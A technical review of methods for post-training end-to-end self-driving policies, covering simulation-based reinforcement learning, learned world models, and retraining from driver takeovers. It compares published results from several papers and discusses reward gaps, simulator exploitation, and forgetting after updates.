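1. A program rebuilds a recorded drive as a scene. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, fits a large number of soft coloured blobs to the recorded images. The simulator can then render the street from places where the camera never was.
2. The policy receives the rendered images and chooses an action. A simple model of the car's motion moves it, and the simulator renders the next images.
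3. A reward function scores the result.
4. Training updates the policy, which then drives again.

Kashyap Chitta writes in *World Modeling for Physical AI* (2026) that companies with deployed vehicles already rebuild logged scenes and alter the traffic in them to train or test policies.

The fourth step has to work out which earlier action caused a collision. Several of the systems below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the network also learns V(s), an estimate of the total future reward from situation s. After each step, the program computes a surprise,

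δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. The advantage of an action adds up the surprises from that step onwards, giving later ones less weight:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Suppose γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95, the car acts five times a second, and a collision gives a reward of −1. If V does not predict the collision and is zero throughout, the last action has an advantage of −1, the action one second earlier −0.74, and the action three seconds earlier −0.40. As V improves, it drops when a collision becomes likely, and most of the blame shifts to the action taken at that moment. With a takeover log, by contrast, a developer has to decide how many seconds before the takeover to treat as bad.

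The collision check and the car's physics do not have to be differentiable, because the update uses only the probability that the policy gave to its own action.

### Practice in rebuilt scenes

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to a camera-based driving network already trained on 2,000 hours of human driving. They picked 4,305 recorded clips of dense traffic with a high collision risk, rebuilt each one in simulation, and kept 337 for testing. The reward has four penalties, each of which also ends the drive: hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human's path, and pointing too far from the human's direction.

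Reinforcement learning alternated with further imitation of human recordings, and the mix mattered:

| Reinforcement steps per imitation step | Collision ratio | Average deviation from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.143 | 0.345 |

The best mix cut collisions from about 77 of the 337 test scenes to 30. The paper's headline threefold reduction is relative to another model, VADv2, which had a collision rate of 0.270 (about 91 scenes), so some of that reduction comes from other differences between RAD and VADv2.

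This gain depended on auxiliary objectives as well as the reward. These objectives train the policy to brake if the collision is ahead, accelerate if it is behind, and steer away from an obstacle at the side. Without them, the collision ratio was 0.249, no better than with imitation. Much of RAD's success therefore depends on engineers specifying roughly what the policy should have done, as a human driver does by taking over.

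Gao, Chen and colleagues froze the layers that detect vehicles and map the road, and trained a separate image encoder and the planning head. Training on simulated crashes therefore cannot correct the frozen layers, although the image encoder might learn to compensate for their errors.

*RAD-2* (2026) splits the planner into a generator that proposes trajectories and a discriminator that ranks them. It trains the discriminator by reinforcement learning, using only clips whose outcomes vary enough across repeated drives.

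### Finding failures without a takeover

*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's failures to choose training scenes. The model plans a path for each recorded scene, and a simple simulator moves the car along that path while the other road users, represented as boxes, repeat their recorded movements. If the car hits something or leaves the road, the scene goes into the training set.

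A diffusion model then varies the traffic by turning random noise, step by step, into movements for all the nearby road users. Engineers can steer it towards cut-ins or near-collisions, and one scene can yield hundreds of variants. The reward covers safety, comfort and progress. To preserve ordinary driving skills, training mixes in recorded driving and penalises divergence between the new policy and the original. The penalty uses KL divergence, which is zero when both policies give every action the same probability.

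*World Engine* reports that post-training a model that had learned from 50,000 scenes helped as much on rare dangerous scenes from nuPlan as about 14 times more ordinary data would have. That figure seems to be extrapolated from a trend, but the paper also reports that post-training helped much more than doubling the data. Each test drive lasted only four seconds, so the result mainly concerns immediate dangers.

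The same method reduced a production system's collisions by up to 45.5% in more than 10,000 simulated scenarios. The system had already trained on over 80,000 hours of driving. An AITO M9 then drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a disengagement. It covered a 65 km route of motorways and elevated roads twice by day and a 70 km route of urban and residential roads once at night. A car that needed a takeover every 100 km on average would still drive 200 km without one about 14% of the time, so the road test is weak evidence of safety.

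### From lane lines to a learned simulator

The company comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot, came to simulation after years of trouble with a hand-made interface. Its founder, George Hotz (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalls that the first network predicted a steering angle from an image and drove for perhaps ten seconds before drifting to one side. The company's solution was a second network that located the lane lines:

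steering = f_steer(image) − α × (average position of the two lane lines).

Suppose small errors push the car 1 cm sideways ten times a second. Uncorrected, it is a metre off course after ten seconds. Correcting a tenth of the offset at every step would hold the car about 10 cm from the centre.

The lane lines made the car usable but limited what it could learn. Unlike a steering angle, which a sensor can measure, a lane line has no clear definition, so people had to decide what the network should look for. Hotz calls lanes the company's "original sin". By 2020, openpilot could drive on a dirt road without lane lines, but ending its reliance on them had required other hand-written code, and in 2023 the system that produced the training targets still used lanes. This is a developer's recollection without measurements, but it shows how an interface that makes a system usable can later limit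 what it learns.

Hotz ended by asking how to train the correction itself without hand-made labels. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives the company's answer. The world model is a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. The main version was trained on 400,000 one-minute clips. It also receives one second of video from later in the recording, which shows where the human driver ended up, so it can output a path back there when the simulated car drifts.

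The policy drives in the generated video and learns to predict this path without access to the future. It receives no reward for avoiding collisions or making progress. The method is closer to DAgger with a learned model as the expert, because the policy trains on situations its own driving creates, with targets from human recordings.

Goff and colleagues compared it with cloning and with a simpler simulator that shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint. The driving tests took place in MetaDrive:

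| Training | Settled in the lane | Completed a lane change | Error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The cloned policy had the lowest error on recordings but failed most of the driving tests. Both simulator-trained policies then went to a group of 500 users for about two months. The software steered for 52% of the distance driven with the world-model version and 48% of the distance driven with the other, while conventional cruise control handled the speed. These figures show that people used the system, but they do not measure safety.

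The image layers still learn to predict lane lines, and they stay frozen while the policy trains. But the steering no longer uses the predicted lines, so a misplaced line does not directly move the car.

### A teacher that never copies a human

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, drops human trajectories as training targets. It first trains a small "privileged" teacher, which receives the exact positions of other road users, the map and the traffic lights. The teacher started from random parameters and practised in 196,608 simulated scenes at once for about 21 hours. A camera-only network then learned to copy the teacher's trajectories. The teacher's reward at each step is

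r = h + (1 − d)(g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆/110).

Here h is the penalty for a collision (−1) or for leaving the road (−2 before an adjustment for speed), and d is 1 if such an event ends the drive. The bonus g is 0.5, given once for reaching a goal. The six q scores, each between 0 and 1, cover crossing lanes, distance from the lane centre, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding. They are multiplied, so a zero on any one makes the product zero. A drive lasts up to 110 steps, so perfect scores on all 110 add up to 1.

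The teacher averaged 93.57 over six nuPlan tests when it used a search to compare up to 64 possible next actions, and it beat a replay of the human's recorded drive in all six. The camera-only planner matched the human driver's score of 94.8 on NAVSIM, which judges short plans made from real camera images. Training on 237,000 extra simulated scenes raised the planner's score to 95.3.

An ablation with a smaller network suggests that the teacher helps by supplying trajectories to other destinations from the same scene, which a recording cannot provide. The network scored 93.92 when trained on human trajectories and 93.61 when trained on the teacher's. Its score rose to 94.41 only when the teacher's trajectories to other destinations were added.

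Xiaomi has also run the teacher on a small fleet, using the cars' own detection and mapping modules, but *DriveZero* does not report the distance driven or the number of takeovers. Training included recorded perception errors so that the planner could learn to tolerate them.

### What the reward leaves out

If a reward omits a rule, training on it gives the policy no incentive to follow that rule. The clearest measurement comes from a separate experiment in which *DriveZero* gave the policy the colour of the lights but no penalty for running them. The violation rate was 3.88%, counting only scenes in which the human had obeyed the light. Adding a red-light term to the reward cut this to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores fell, by 1.21 to 3.14 points, because the benchmark does not count red-light violations. A developer who chose by score would have kept the version that ran more red lights.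 The teacher that scored 93.57 also had no red-light term in its reward.

Courtesy is harder to measure, but the NAVSIM results show how a score can undervalue it:

| Component | Human | DriveZero with extra scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
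| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The planner beats the human only on progress. In some of the scenes *DriveZero* shows, the human waits on a clear road while the planner drives on. The human may have been needlessly hesitant or letting someone else go first, but either counts as lost progress in the score.

The usual remedy is to bring human driving back into training. In RAD, adding imitation kept the car closer to the human's path than reinforcement learning alone did. *OPTED* (2026) instead changed its teacher's reward to obtain smooth driving at human-like speeds. *DriveZero* cites work by Cornelisse and colleagues in which a small amount of human driving data moved self-taught cars towards human conventions. These remedies seem reasonable, but a car could learn a particular city's merging habits only from data that reflect them. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey,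 still lists the joint design of rewards and exploration as a central open problem.

### Traffic that does not respond

In RAD, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, which Gao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If the car slows to let someone merge, the vehicle behind may hit it, and the policy may learn not to slow.

Rule-driven traffic responds, but not necessarily as people would. The nuPlan results show how much the choice matters. The averages below cover three sets of scenarios:

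| Driver | Recorded traffic | Rule-driven traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's drive | 91.17 | 74.99 |
| DriveZero's teacher, with search | 94.20 | 92.93 |

The human's driving is identical in both columns, but it scores 16 points lower in rule-driven traffic because a replay cannot adapt when the other vehicles behave differently than they did in the recording. The teacher's 18-point lead in rule-driven traffic is therefore weak evidence about human skill, and its 3-point lead in recorded traffic is the fairer comparison.

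One remedy is self-play, in which the policy also controls nearby vehicles. When it controlled up to ten of them, the teacher averaged 93.11 without search, compared with 93.01 with ordinary training. Xiaomi attributes the lack of a clear gain to nuPlan's rule-driven traffic. It still used self-play for its road vehicles.

Developers can also check a simulator against road tests. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions of a policy and found that the simulator ranked them in the same order as tests on real cars, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because versions with higher simulator scores made fewer of these errors on the road. With only six versions, the true correlations could be much weaker. The comparison also doesn't rule out that a policy trained further in the simulator would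 learn to exploit the simulator's weaknesses.

### Exploiting the simulator

Goff and colleagues describe a weakness in the simulator that shifts recorded images. Shifting an image leaves visual flaws that depend on how far the simulated car is from the recorded one. A policy can use these flaws to tell how far off course it is and steer back without learning to recognise the lane. This cue is missing on a real road because the images don't have those flaws.

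To keep the policy from depending on flaws in the simulated images, Goff and colleagues add noise to the image features during training, which limits the features to about 700 bits of information. Each feature can carry ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the ratio of signal to noise, so a feature with equal signal and noise carries half a bit. With so little capacity, the features should retain information about the road but not the flaws. The policy scored perfectly on lane-keeping in MetaDrive, which renders its images differently, and this suggests that it did not depend on the flaws. But Goff and colleagues give no result without the limit, so they have not measured how much the flaws matter or how much the noise helps.

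A policy can also fit the scorer too closely. DriveZero's camera planner learns to rank its trajectories by the same components that NAVSIM uses, so part of its high score may come from training on the benchmark's own criteria. But the version with extra scenes also scored 46.6 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark it was not specifically trained for, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier method.

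### The human judgements that remain

These methods remove the person at the wheel, but people still decide what counts as good driving. The human driver's path defines two of RAD's four penalties. World Engine prioritizes near-collisions and moments when the car deviates widely from human driving. DriveZero's training goals are places the human driver later reached, and engineers chose its six quality scores and the size of every penalty. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) relies less on human driving, since its teacher trains without recorded trajectories, starting positions, goals or traffic. Engineers still write the rules that place vehicles on real maps and set goals 20 to 100 metres ahead.

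The choice of scenes also depends on how failure is defined. World Engine's search flags a scene if the car hits something or leaves the road. If the car passed a sanitation worker with 30 cm to spare, their bounding boxes would not touch and the search would discard the scene, although a human might well have taken over. Takeovers can therefore reveal failures that the score misses. If those scenes were added to the simulator but the reward stayed the same, it still would not penalize the close pass. Someone has to write a term for whatever the score misses, or fit part of the score to the takeovers.

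## Studies of takeovers recorded on public roads

Ren and colleagues fitted a score to takeovers logged by production cars. Such logs rarely show why the driver took over or what the software would have done next. Two related projects worked with takeovers from robotaxis and city buses. All three projects needed a way to handle takeovers that happened when the software was not at fault.

Navigation problems, such as missing a turn, caused 35.8% of the takeovers in Ren and colleagues' raw logs. Lane changes caused 33.5%, obstacle avoidance caused 22.3%, and braking, traffic signals and other problems caused the rest. An automatic process removed recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path, leaving the 11,162 segments and about four million frames, and nobody had to draw corrected trajectories by hand.

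### Moving the correction earlier

For the seconds before a takeover, Ren and colleagues generate alternatives to the recorded path, beginning with the human's own manoeuvre. Let p(s) be the car's recorded position s seconds after the current moment. A path shifted by Δ seconds has the positions

p(s + Δ) − p(Δ),

so it starts where the car is now but repeats what the car did Δ seconds later. If the human brakes two seconds from now, a shift of 1.5 seconds gives a path that brakes after half a second. Each moment gets five shifts, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

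At 10 metres per second, the longest shift moves the manoeuvre 25 metres back along the road, so shifting works badly on a sharp curve. The program rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading by more than 30 degrees, and uses a random variation of the recorded path instead. These limits are loose, since they allow a path that starts at 5 metres per second when the car is travelling at 10, and a car cannot change speed that suddenly. The network learns to copy the winning path, though Ren and colleagues do not claim that a car could drive each path exactly.

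The deployed model's 32 plans are also candidates. The program makes three variants of each plan by multiplying all its forward distances by one random factor and all its sideways distances by another. About two-thirds of these factors lie between 0.7 and 1.3. With a forward factor of 0.7, a plan that covers 60 metres in six seconds covers 42 instead, so the car makes the same manoeuvre more slowly. The 32 plans, their 96 variants, the five shifted paths and the recorded path make 134 candidates for each moment.

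### A scorer that needs no pairs

A separate network, the scorer, rates each candidate using the driving model's internal features. Because road logs lack the matched pairs of actions that TakeAD used, the scorer learns from two other signals.

One signal comes from uneventful automated driving and from the human's driving after a takeover. There, the scorer learns to prefer the candidate closest to the path the car actually took. The loss is

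−log(e^(s₁) / Σ e^(sᵢ)),

where s₁ is the score of the closest candidate and the sum covers every candidate except the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this signal has only a tenth of its usual weight, and the recorded path counts as a negative example. The additional loss is

log(1 + e^(s_rec − s_alt)),

where s_rec is the recorded path's score and s_alt is the logarithm of the average of e^s over the alternatives. If the recorded path scores one point more than s_alt, the loss is 1.31. If it scores one point less, the loss is 0.31.

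The negative example shows that the recorded path led to a takeover, but not which alternative would have been better. The scorer has to infer that mainly from ordinary driving in similar scenes. It also learns from the human's driving immediately after the takeover, which gets full weight, so a hard swerve in the first second counts as much as calm driving 20 seconds later. This weighting is questionable because Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* that drivers' behaviour changes during a takeover in ways that models of ordinary driving cannot describe.

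Ren and colleagues tested the scorer on 15,202 frames of human driving without takeovers. The path it chose was on average 1.56 metres from the human's over six seconds, compared with 1.75 metres for a scorer trained without the negative examples and 5.00 metres for a random choice. The takeovers improved its choices even in ordinary driving. However, the closest candidate was on average 0.33 metres from the human's path, and the scorer picked it in 12% of frames. Some of the other paths it chose may have been equally good.

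The trained scorer replaces a recorded target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. The planning head and the head that selects among its trajectories then train on the resulting targets. The scorer does not run in the car, so the update adds no computing time there.

### Results in rebuilt scenes

The test used 596 scenes from takeover logs that Ren and colleagues had kept out of training. They rebuilt the scenes with 4D Gaussian splatting, which extends the soft-blob technique to moving scenes. They then excluded runs with hardware problems, which left 587 scenes. The main checks were that the model output valid trajectories and that the car did not hit another road user, a fixed obstacle or a kerb. The table's scene counts for each type are calculated from the published percentages.

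| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Training against the scorer | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 88.16% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 73.68% | 82.46% |
| Bypassing an obstacle | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 36.73% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 76.72% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 70.21% | 72.34% |
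| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 77.34% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation, which copies the recorded paths unchanged, succeeded in 26 more scenes than the deployed model, and the full method succeeded in 37 more than direct imitation. Choosing better targets therefore contributed more than the recorded takeovers did on their own. Direct imitation succeeded in five fewer cut-ins and one fewer bypass than the deployed model. Losses like these are consistent with imitation teaching late reactions, but they are too few to establish that it did any harm.

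Training against the scorer freezes the scorer's parameters and backpropagates the gradient of its score into the planning head. This performed worse than using the scorer to pick targets, even though the path from the score to the planner is fully differentiable. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's trajectories drift away from those the scorer was trained on, which makes the scores unreliable. The full method reduces this risk because the scorer only ranks candidates built from the original model's plans and the recorded driving.

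Some of the other comparisons use slightly different sets of valid scenes, on which the full method scored 81.39% or 81.48%:

| Change to the method | Success rate | Full method on the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained with paired preferences | 76.31% | 81.39% |
| Scorer trained without a takeover signal | 77.16% | 81.39% |
| Replacement without the time limit and margin | 79.36% | 81.39% |
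| No random variants of the model's plans | 73.23% | 81.48% |
| Five variants of each plan instead of three | 78.62% | 81.48% |
| One shift of the human's correction instead of five | 75.25% | 81.48% |
| Three shifts | 75.93% | 81.48% |

The paired version treated the recorded path as the preferred one, even when its first seconds contained the software's mistake, so it replaced fewer targets than the full method (28.98% against 34.39%). Unrestricted replacement replaced too many (77.87%), which shows that an imperfect scorer can also spoil targets that were already good. However, the difference between unrestricted replacement and the full method is only 12 scenes.

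Going from one shift to three added 0.7 percentage points, while going from three to five added 5.6. The longest shifts may be especially useful, or the difference may partly reflect chance variation between training runs, which Ren and colleagues do not quantify. The gain of 63 scenes over the deployed model is much better supported than the ranking of the smaller changes.

### What this test could not show

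Because all the layers that process sensor data stayed frozen, the update could not repair a perception error at its source. In one published example, the heads could fix the fault. When a pedestrian entered the road, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier, at about 3.8 m/s², and nearly stopped. The original model was already slowing down, so the frozen features probably contained some evidence of danger. Ren and colleagues classify takeovers by manoeuvre, not by the part at fault, so it is impossible to tell how many needed a change in perception. They plan to extend the training to the whole model.

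Navigation was the most common problem in the logs, but the checks were based on valid output and collisions, so a car that missed its turn could pass if it hit nothing. This may be one reason the deployed model passed 71% of scenes from takeover logs. Other possible reasons are that the driver intervened needlessly or that the fault did not recur in the rebuilt scene.

As in RAD, surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements. After the takeover, those movements were partly responses to the human's driving, so a model that drives like the human fits the traffic best. The replay can also make a scene too easy, because a recorded driver who yielded to the human will yield to the software too. This matters most for cut-ins, encounters with oncoming traffic and left turns, where the outcome depends on how two drivers respond to each other.

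### Robotaxi takeovers with a cause in the traffic

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify needless takeovers before training. They analysed 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in the CARLA simulator. In 100 of them, a cyclist or pedestrian rushes across the road, and in another 100 an overtaking vehicle cuts in sharply. A separate policy, which had trained in CARLA by reinforcement learning, learned from these cases, so the takeovers gave it realistic situations but not examples of its own mistakes.

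The method looks for behaviour by other road users that the policy rarely met in training:

1. A prediction network, trained on the policy's past experience, generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. It allows for several styles of behaviour and varies the steering and acceleration within each.
2. A smoothing method turns these positions into a probability distribution.
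3. If the road user's real position has a probability below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as unfamiliar.
4. The program searches the recording before the takeover and marks each road user's first unfamiliar moment as the start of the cause.

If nobody did anything unfamiliar, the program labels the takeover "casual" and excludes it from training. The threshold is hard to apply reliably because 1,000 samples provide little direct evidence about events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the result depends partly on how the method smooths the tails of the distribution.

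For the remaining takeovers, the program creates variations in which the policy can practise. In some, the road user follows the recorded path until the unfamiliar behaviour begins. A driving model then controls the road user, so the dangerous move probably never happens. These variations should keep the policy from braking for every cyclist. In others, the road user makes the dangerous move and reacts to the car only afterwards, which teaches the policy to cope with a cyclist who rushes out. The program chooses between the two kinds at random.

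Zhou and colleagues trained on fewer than 5% of the cases of each type. The tests included similar dangerous scenes and milder ones, such as a cyclist who speeds up only slightly.

| Training | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the logs | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Variations from a random starting moment | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
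| Variations from the detected cause | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

A drive passes if the car neither collides nor gets stuck. With the detected cause, the car therefore still got stuck in 18% of the crossing tests and 13% of the cut-in tests, while the policy trained on replayed logs never got stuck. Zhou and colleagues say their method prevents excessive caution, but in these tests it only reduced that caution compared with the random version.

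They also tried starting the variations at fixed moments. Starting at the takeover itself produced almost no improvement, and the earliest starting moment was not the best. This supports the view that the useful moment to learn from comes before the takeover and differs from case to case.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the switch from recorded to reactive traffic in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*. Their agent learns from a single disengagement, which is useful because many disengagements never recur in exactly the same form. The switch has to preserve the cause of the disengagement without letting the agent memorise one recording. They report that the agent learned to handle the original case and similar ones. Zhou and colleagues added a more explicit way of finding the cause.

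### What the detector misses

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the detector could set aside needless takeovers by treating each of 2,400 frames of normal driving as a casual takeover. The detector correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them, and in 99.7% when it considered only road users within 20 metres. In a second test, the perception system overlooked litter on the road, so a stand-in for the human driver stopped the car. The detector correctly found no cause in the policy in 94.7% of 600 frames.

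Both tests contain only cases that the detector should reject, so a program that rejected everything would score 100% on each. Zhou and colleagues show examples in which the detector identifies the right road user as the cause, but they do not report how many real policy failures it would reject.

That number could be large, because the method looks for causes only in the behaviour of other road users. A car may miss its turn or change lanes badly while everyone around it behaves normally. The detector would then find no cause, and a real mistake would be left out of training. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable measure of how difficult a behaviour is to handle. A policy may have encountered thousands of merging vehicles and still merge badly. It is right not to change the policy because of the litter, but someone still has to send that case to the perception team.

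### Buses on fixed routes

On fixed routes, developers can prepare the maps and tune the perception in advance, so many of the remaining takeovers come from the planner, often at the same few junctions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DTCCL*, studied buses on such routes. The buses' planner had first learned from about a million samples of human driving in nuPlan. In one case, the perception system correctly detected a red light but the planner still proposed to drive on, so the fault clearly lay in the planner, which the takeover would be used to retrain.

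Yang and colleagues rebuild each takeover in simulation, let the original planner drive, and keep only the cases in which it consistently fails. This leaves 756 cases for training.

Each case then gets two sets of variations. The positive ones change the bus's position or speed slightly, or remove vehicles that have no influence on its decision. The negative ones make larger changes that affect safety, such as adding a slow vehicle ahead or removing one that matters. A contrastive loss compares the planner's internal features for the three versions of a scene:

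L = −log[e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ))].

Here a is the similarity between the original and the positive version, b is the similarity between the original and the negative version, and τ controls how strongly the difference between a and b affects the loss. With τ = 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.69 when the two similarities are equal and 0.13 when a exceeds b by 0.2. Training therefore makes the features sensitive to vehicles that matter but not to others, which addresses the causal confusion that a few takeovers can otherwise increase.

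The full training objective also includes imitation of the human's correction and a penalty for moving too far from the previous planner. Yang and colleagues tested the resulting planner in more than 2,500 simulated takeover scenes. Higher values in the table are better.

| Measure | Before | Direct imitation | Imitation with positive variations | DTCCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 44.56 | 51.53 | 51.23 | 69.66 |
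| Avoiding collisions | 94.61 | 94.49 | 94.05 | 96.48 |
| Time to collision | 42.87 | 60.04 | 60.72 | 85.67 |
| Progress | 41.08 | 44.50 | 37.74 | 75.42 |
| Comfort | 61.28 | 60.88 | 61.00 | 58.70 |

The paper describes its main improvement, 48.6%, as a gain over direct retraining in one place and over the original planner in another. The published scores instead imply gains of 35% over direct retraining and 56% over the original planner. Either would be a large gain, mostly in progress and time to collision.

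Additional data alone did not help, since imitation with positive variations scored slightly lower than direct imitation. The improvement seems to have come from contrastive training with negative examples. But on a fixed route, test scenes can come from the same junctions as training scenes. Such a test is appropriate for a bus that repeats the route, but it is weak evidence that the planner would improve on another route.

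### Deciding whether a takeover was deserved

| Method | Which takeovers count | What training changes | Retest of old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | All of them, but the scorer decides at each moment whether to replace the target | Planning and selection heads | No closed-loop test of ordinary driving |
| Zhou and colleagues | Those in which another road user behaved in an unfamiliar way | A policy that receives positions and speeds directly | Milder versions of the takeover scenes |
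| Yang and colleagues | Those in which the original planner fails again in simulation | The planner | Required before release, but results cover only takeover scenes |

When a driver takes over because the car is passing a sanitation worker too closely, Ren and colleagues' method treats the preceding seconds of driving as possibly faulty and searches for a better path. Whether Yang and colleagues' filter kept the case would depend on whether the simulator counted the close pass as a failure. Zhou and colleagues' detector would keep the case only if the worker had moved in an unfamiliar way.

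If the takeover was needless because the car was about to brake anyway, both filters would probably discard it. Ren and colleagues would keep it and count the recorded path as a negative example. That path ends with the human's needless braking, and the candidates include the car's original plan, so training will reinforce that plan if the scorer ranks it highest. This is a clever way to use doubtful takeovers, but it relies on a scorer that often fails to pick the closest path even in ordinary driving.

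The two possible filtering errors also have different consequences. Keeping needless takeovers can make a car hesitant, while discarding justified ones leaves a known fault uncorrected. A fleet with thousands of logs can use a strict filter for its first training set, provided people review some of the rejected cases. None of the three papers compares its filter with the judgement of the drivers who took over, although that would be the most direct test.

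### Forgetting after an update

A planner that improves in takeover scenes may become worse elsewhere. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (2023) warns that more training data do not always improve a driving policy, and presents a method intended to maintain or improve performance with every update. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by training only two heads and by keeping the recorded targets in normal driving. But their closed-loop test contains only takeover scenes, so it does not measure whether the car still drives as well in normal driving.

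Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, measured forgetting directly, though with recordings of human driving in nuPlan instead of takeovers. They trained two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of scenes, one group after another. Some versions updated every parameter, while others trained only small adapters inside a frozen network. Two of the adapter versions had further protection. One replayed 512 stored samples from each earlier group, and the other removed the part of each gradient most likely to disturb what the adapters had learned from earlier groups. The table shows the closed-loop score, from 0 to 1, in 56 scenes after one complete sequence.

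| Update | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All parameters | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapters with filtered gradients | 0.406 | 0.832 |

In the main experiment of 24 training runs, no updated planner measurably improved on the one it started from. A test with 56 scenes could miss a small gain, but in a test with 630 scenes all eight updated planners scored below the originals. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss, raising the score of the fully updated PlanTF from 0.258 to 0.480, still below its starting score. Forgetting earlier groups while training on later ones therefore explains only part of the decline.

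Diffusion Planner lost old skills even with most of its network frozen. With adapters alone, it failed 28 of the 48 scenes it had previously passed and newly passed only two. Most of these failures came from a single group of scenes, and their effect on the final score depended on whether later training could undo them. With replay, the planner lost one scene and gained two. Other methods that rely on frozen layers to preserve old skills could have the same problem, although Ren and colleagues' mix of ordinary and corrected driving may work somewhat like replay.

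Open-loop tests would have missed part of the problem, because PlanTF's predicted paths were closer to the recordings after 6 of its 12 runs, while its closed-loop score fell after all 12. An average score can also stay the same when the car loses one skill and gains another. Li and colleagues recommend comparing every update with the planner in service and counting the scenes that the old version passed and the new one fails.

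Li and colleagues grouped these planners' training scenes by type and did not select them based on the planners' mistakes. The results therefore leave open whether takeovers can improve a deployed car, and Ren and colleagues' gain is evidence that they can. The results also show why a high score in takeover scenes is not enough to approve a release. DTCCL's procedure addresses this by requiring an updated planner to pass tests on both ordinary driving and takeover scenes, and by keeping the old planner if the updated one fails.

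### From rebuilt scenes back to the road

These three projects use takeovers recorded on public roads, but their results come from simulation. Ren and colleagues rebuilt camera images and laser readings, Zhou and colleagues used CARLA, and Yang and colleagues used their own simulator. None reports how often people had to take over from the updated software on the road. World Engine tested a retrained system on the road, but the drive was short, and the system had learned from simulated outcomes rather than from the drivers' corrections.

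Ren and colleagues also cite *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Haohan Yang et al., *Nature Communications*, 2026) when discussing learning from a deployed model's own experience on the road.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes smaller-scale, real-world navigation tests of repeated correction, with nine cycles of driving and retraining in which an expert took over when necessary. In one test, an obstacle vehicle cut in from the side, and the expert typically stopped abruptly. These stops kept the car safe, but after several cycles the policy learned to steer behind the vehicle instead, which avoided some unnecessary stops. However, the policy had several chances to improve on the same manoeuvre in one repeated scenario, whereas a customer's car may meet a given situation only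 once.

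## What deployed fleets and their drivers show

Companies with cars on public roads have far more corrections to learn from than any research group, but they publish much less about how they use those corrections. Their talks and blog posts contain mostly claims that outsiders cannot check. Files from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, are more informative. They document one fault in Waymo's driverless cars from its first known appearance, through a software fix, to an investigation into why similar incidents continued.

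### What Tesla, Wayve and Waymo disclose

Tesla's driver-assistance software requires the owner to supervise, so every owner can correct it. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, wrote that a single network turns sensor data into driving commands, and that gradients flow from the commands back to the sensor inputs. If so, a correction could in principle change any layer. He did not specify whether every update trains the whole network, or what the training target is for the seconds before an owner takes over.

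Wayve, a London company that also builds end-to-end networks, has described one use of interventions in detail. In 2018, Alex Kendall and colleagues there trained a small network by reinforcement learning on a 250-metre stretch of road, rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. The takeover ended the attempt, but the network was not trained to imitate the driver's correction. This early experiment is a poor guide to how Wayve trains its much larger current models.

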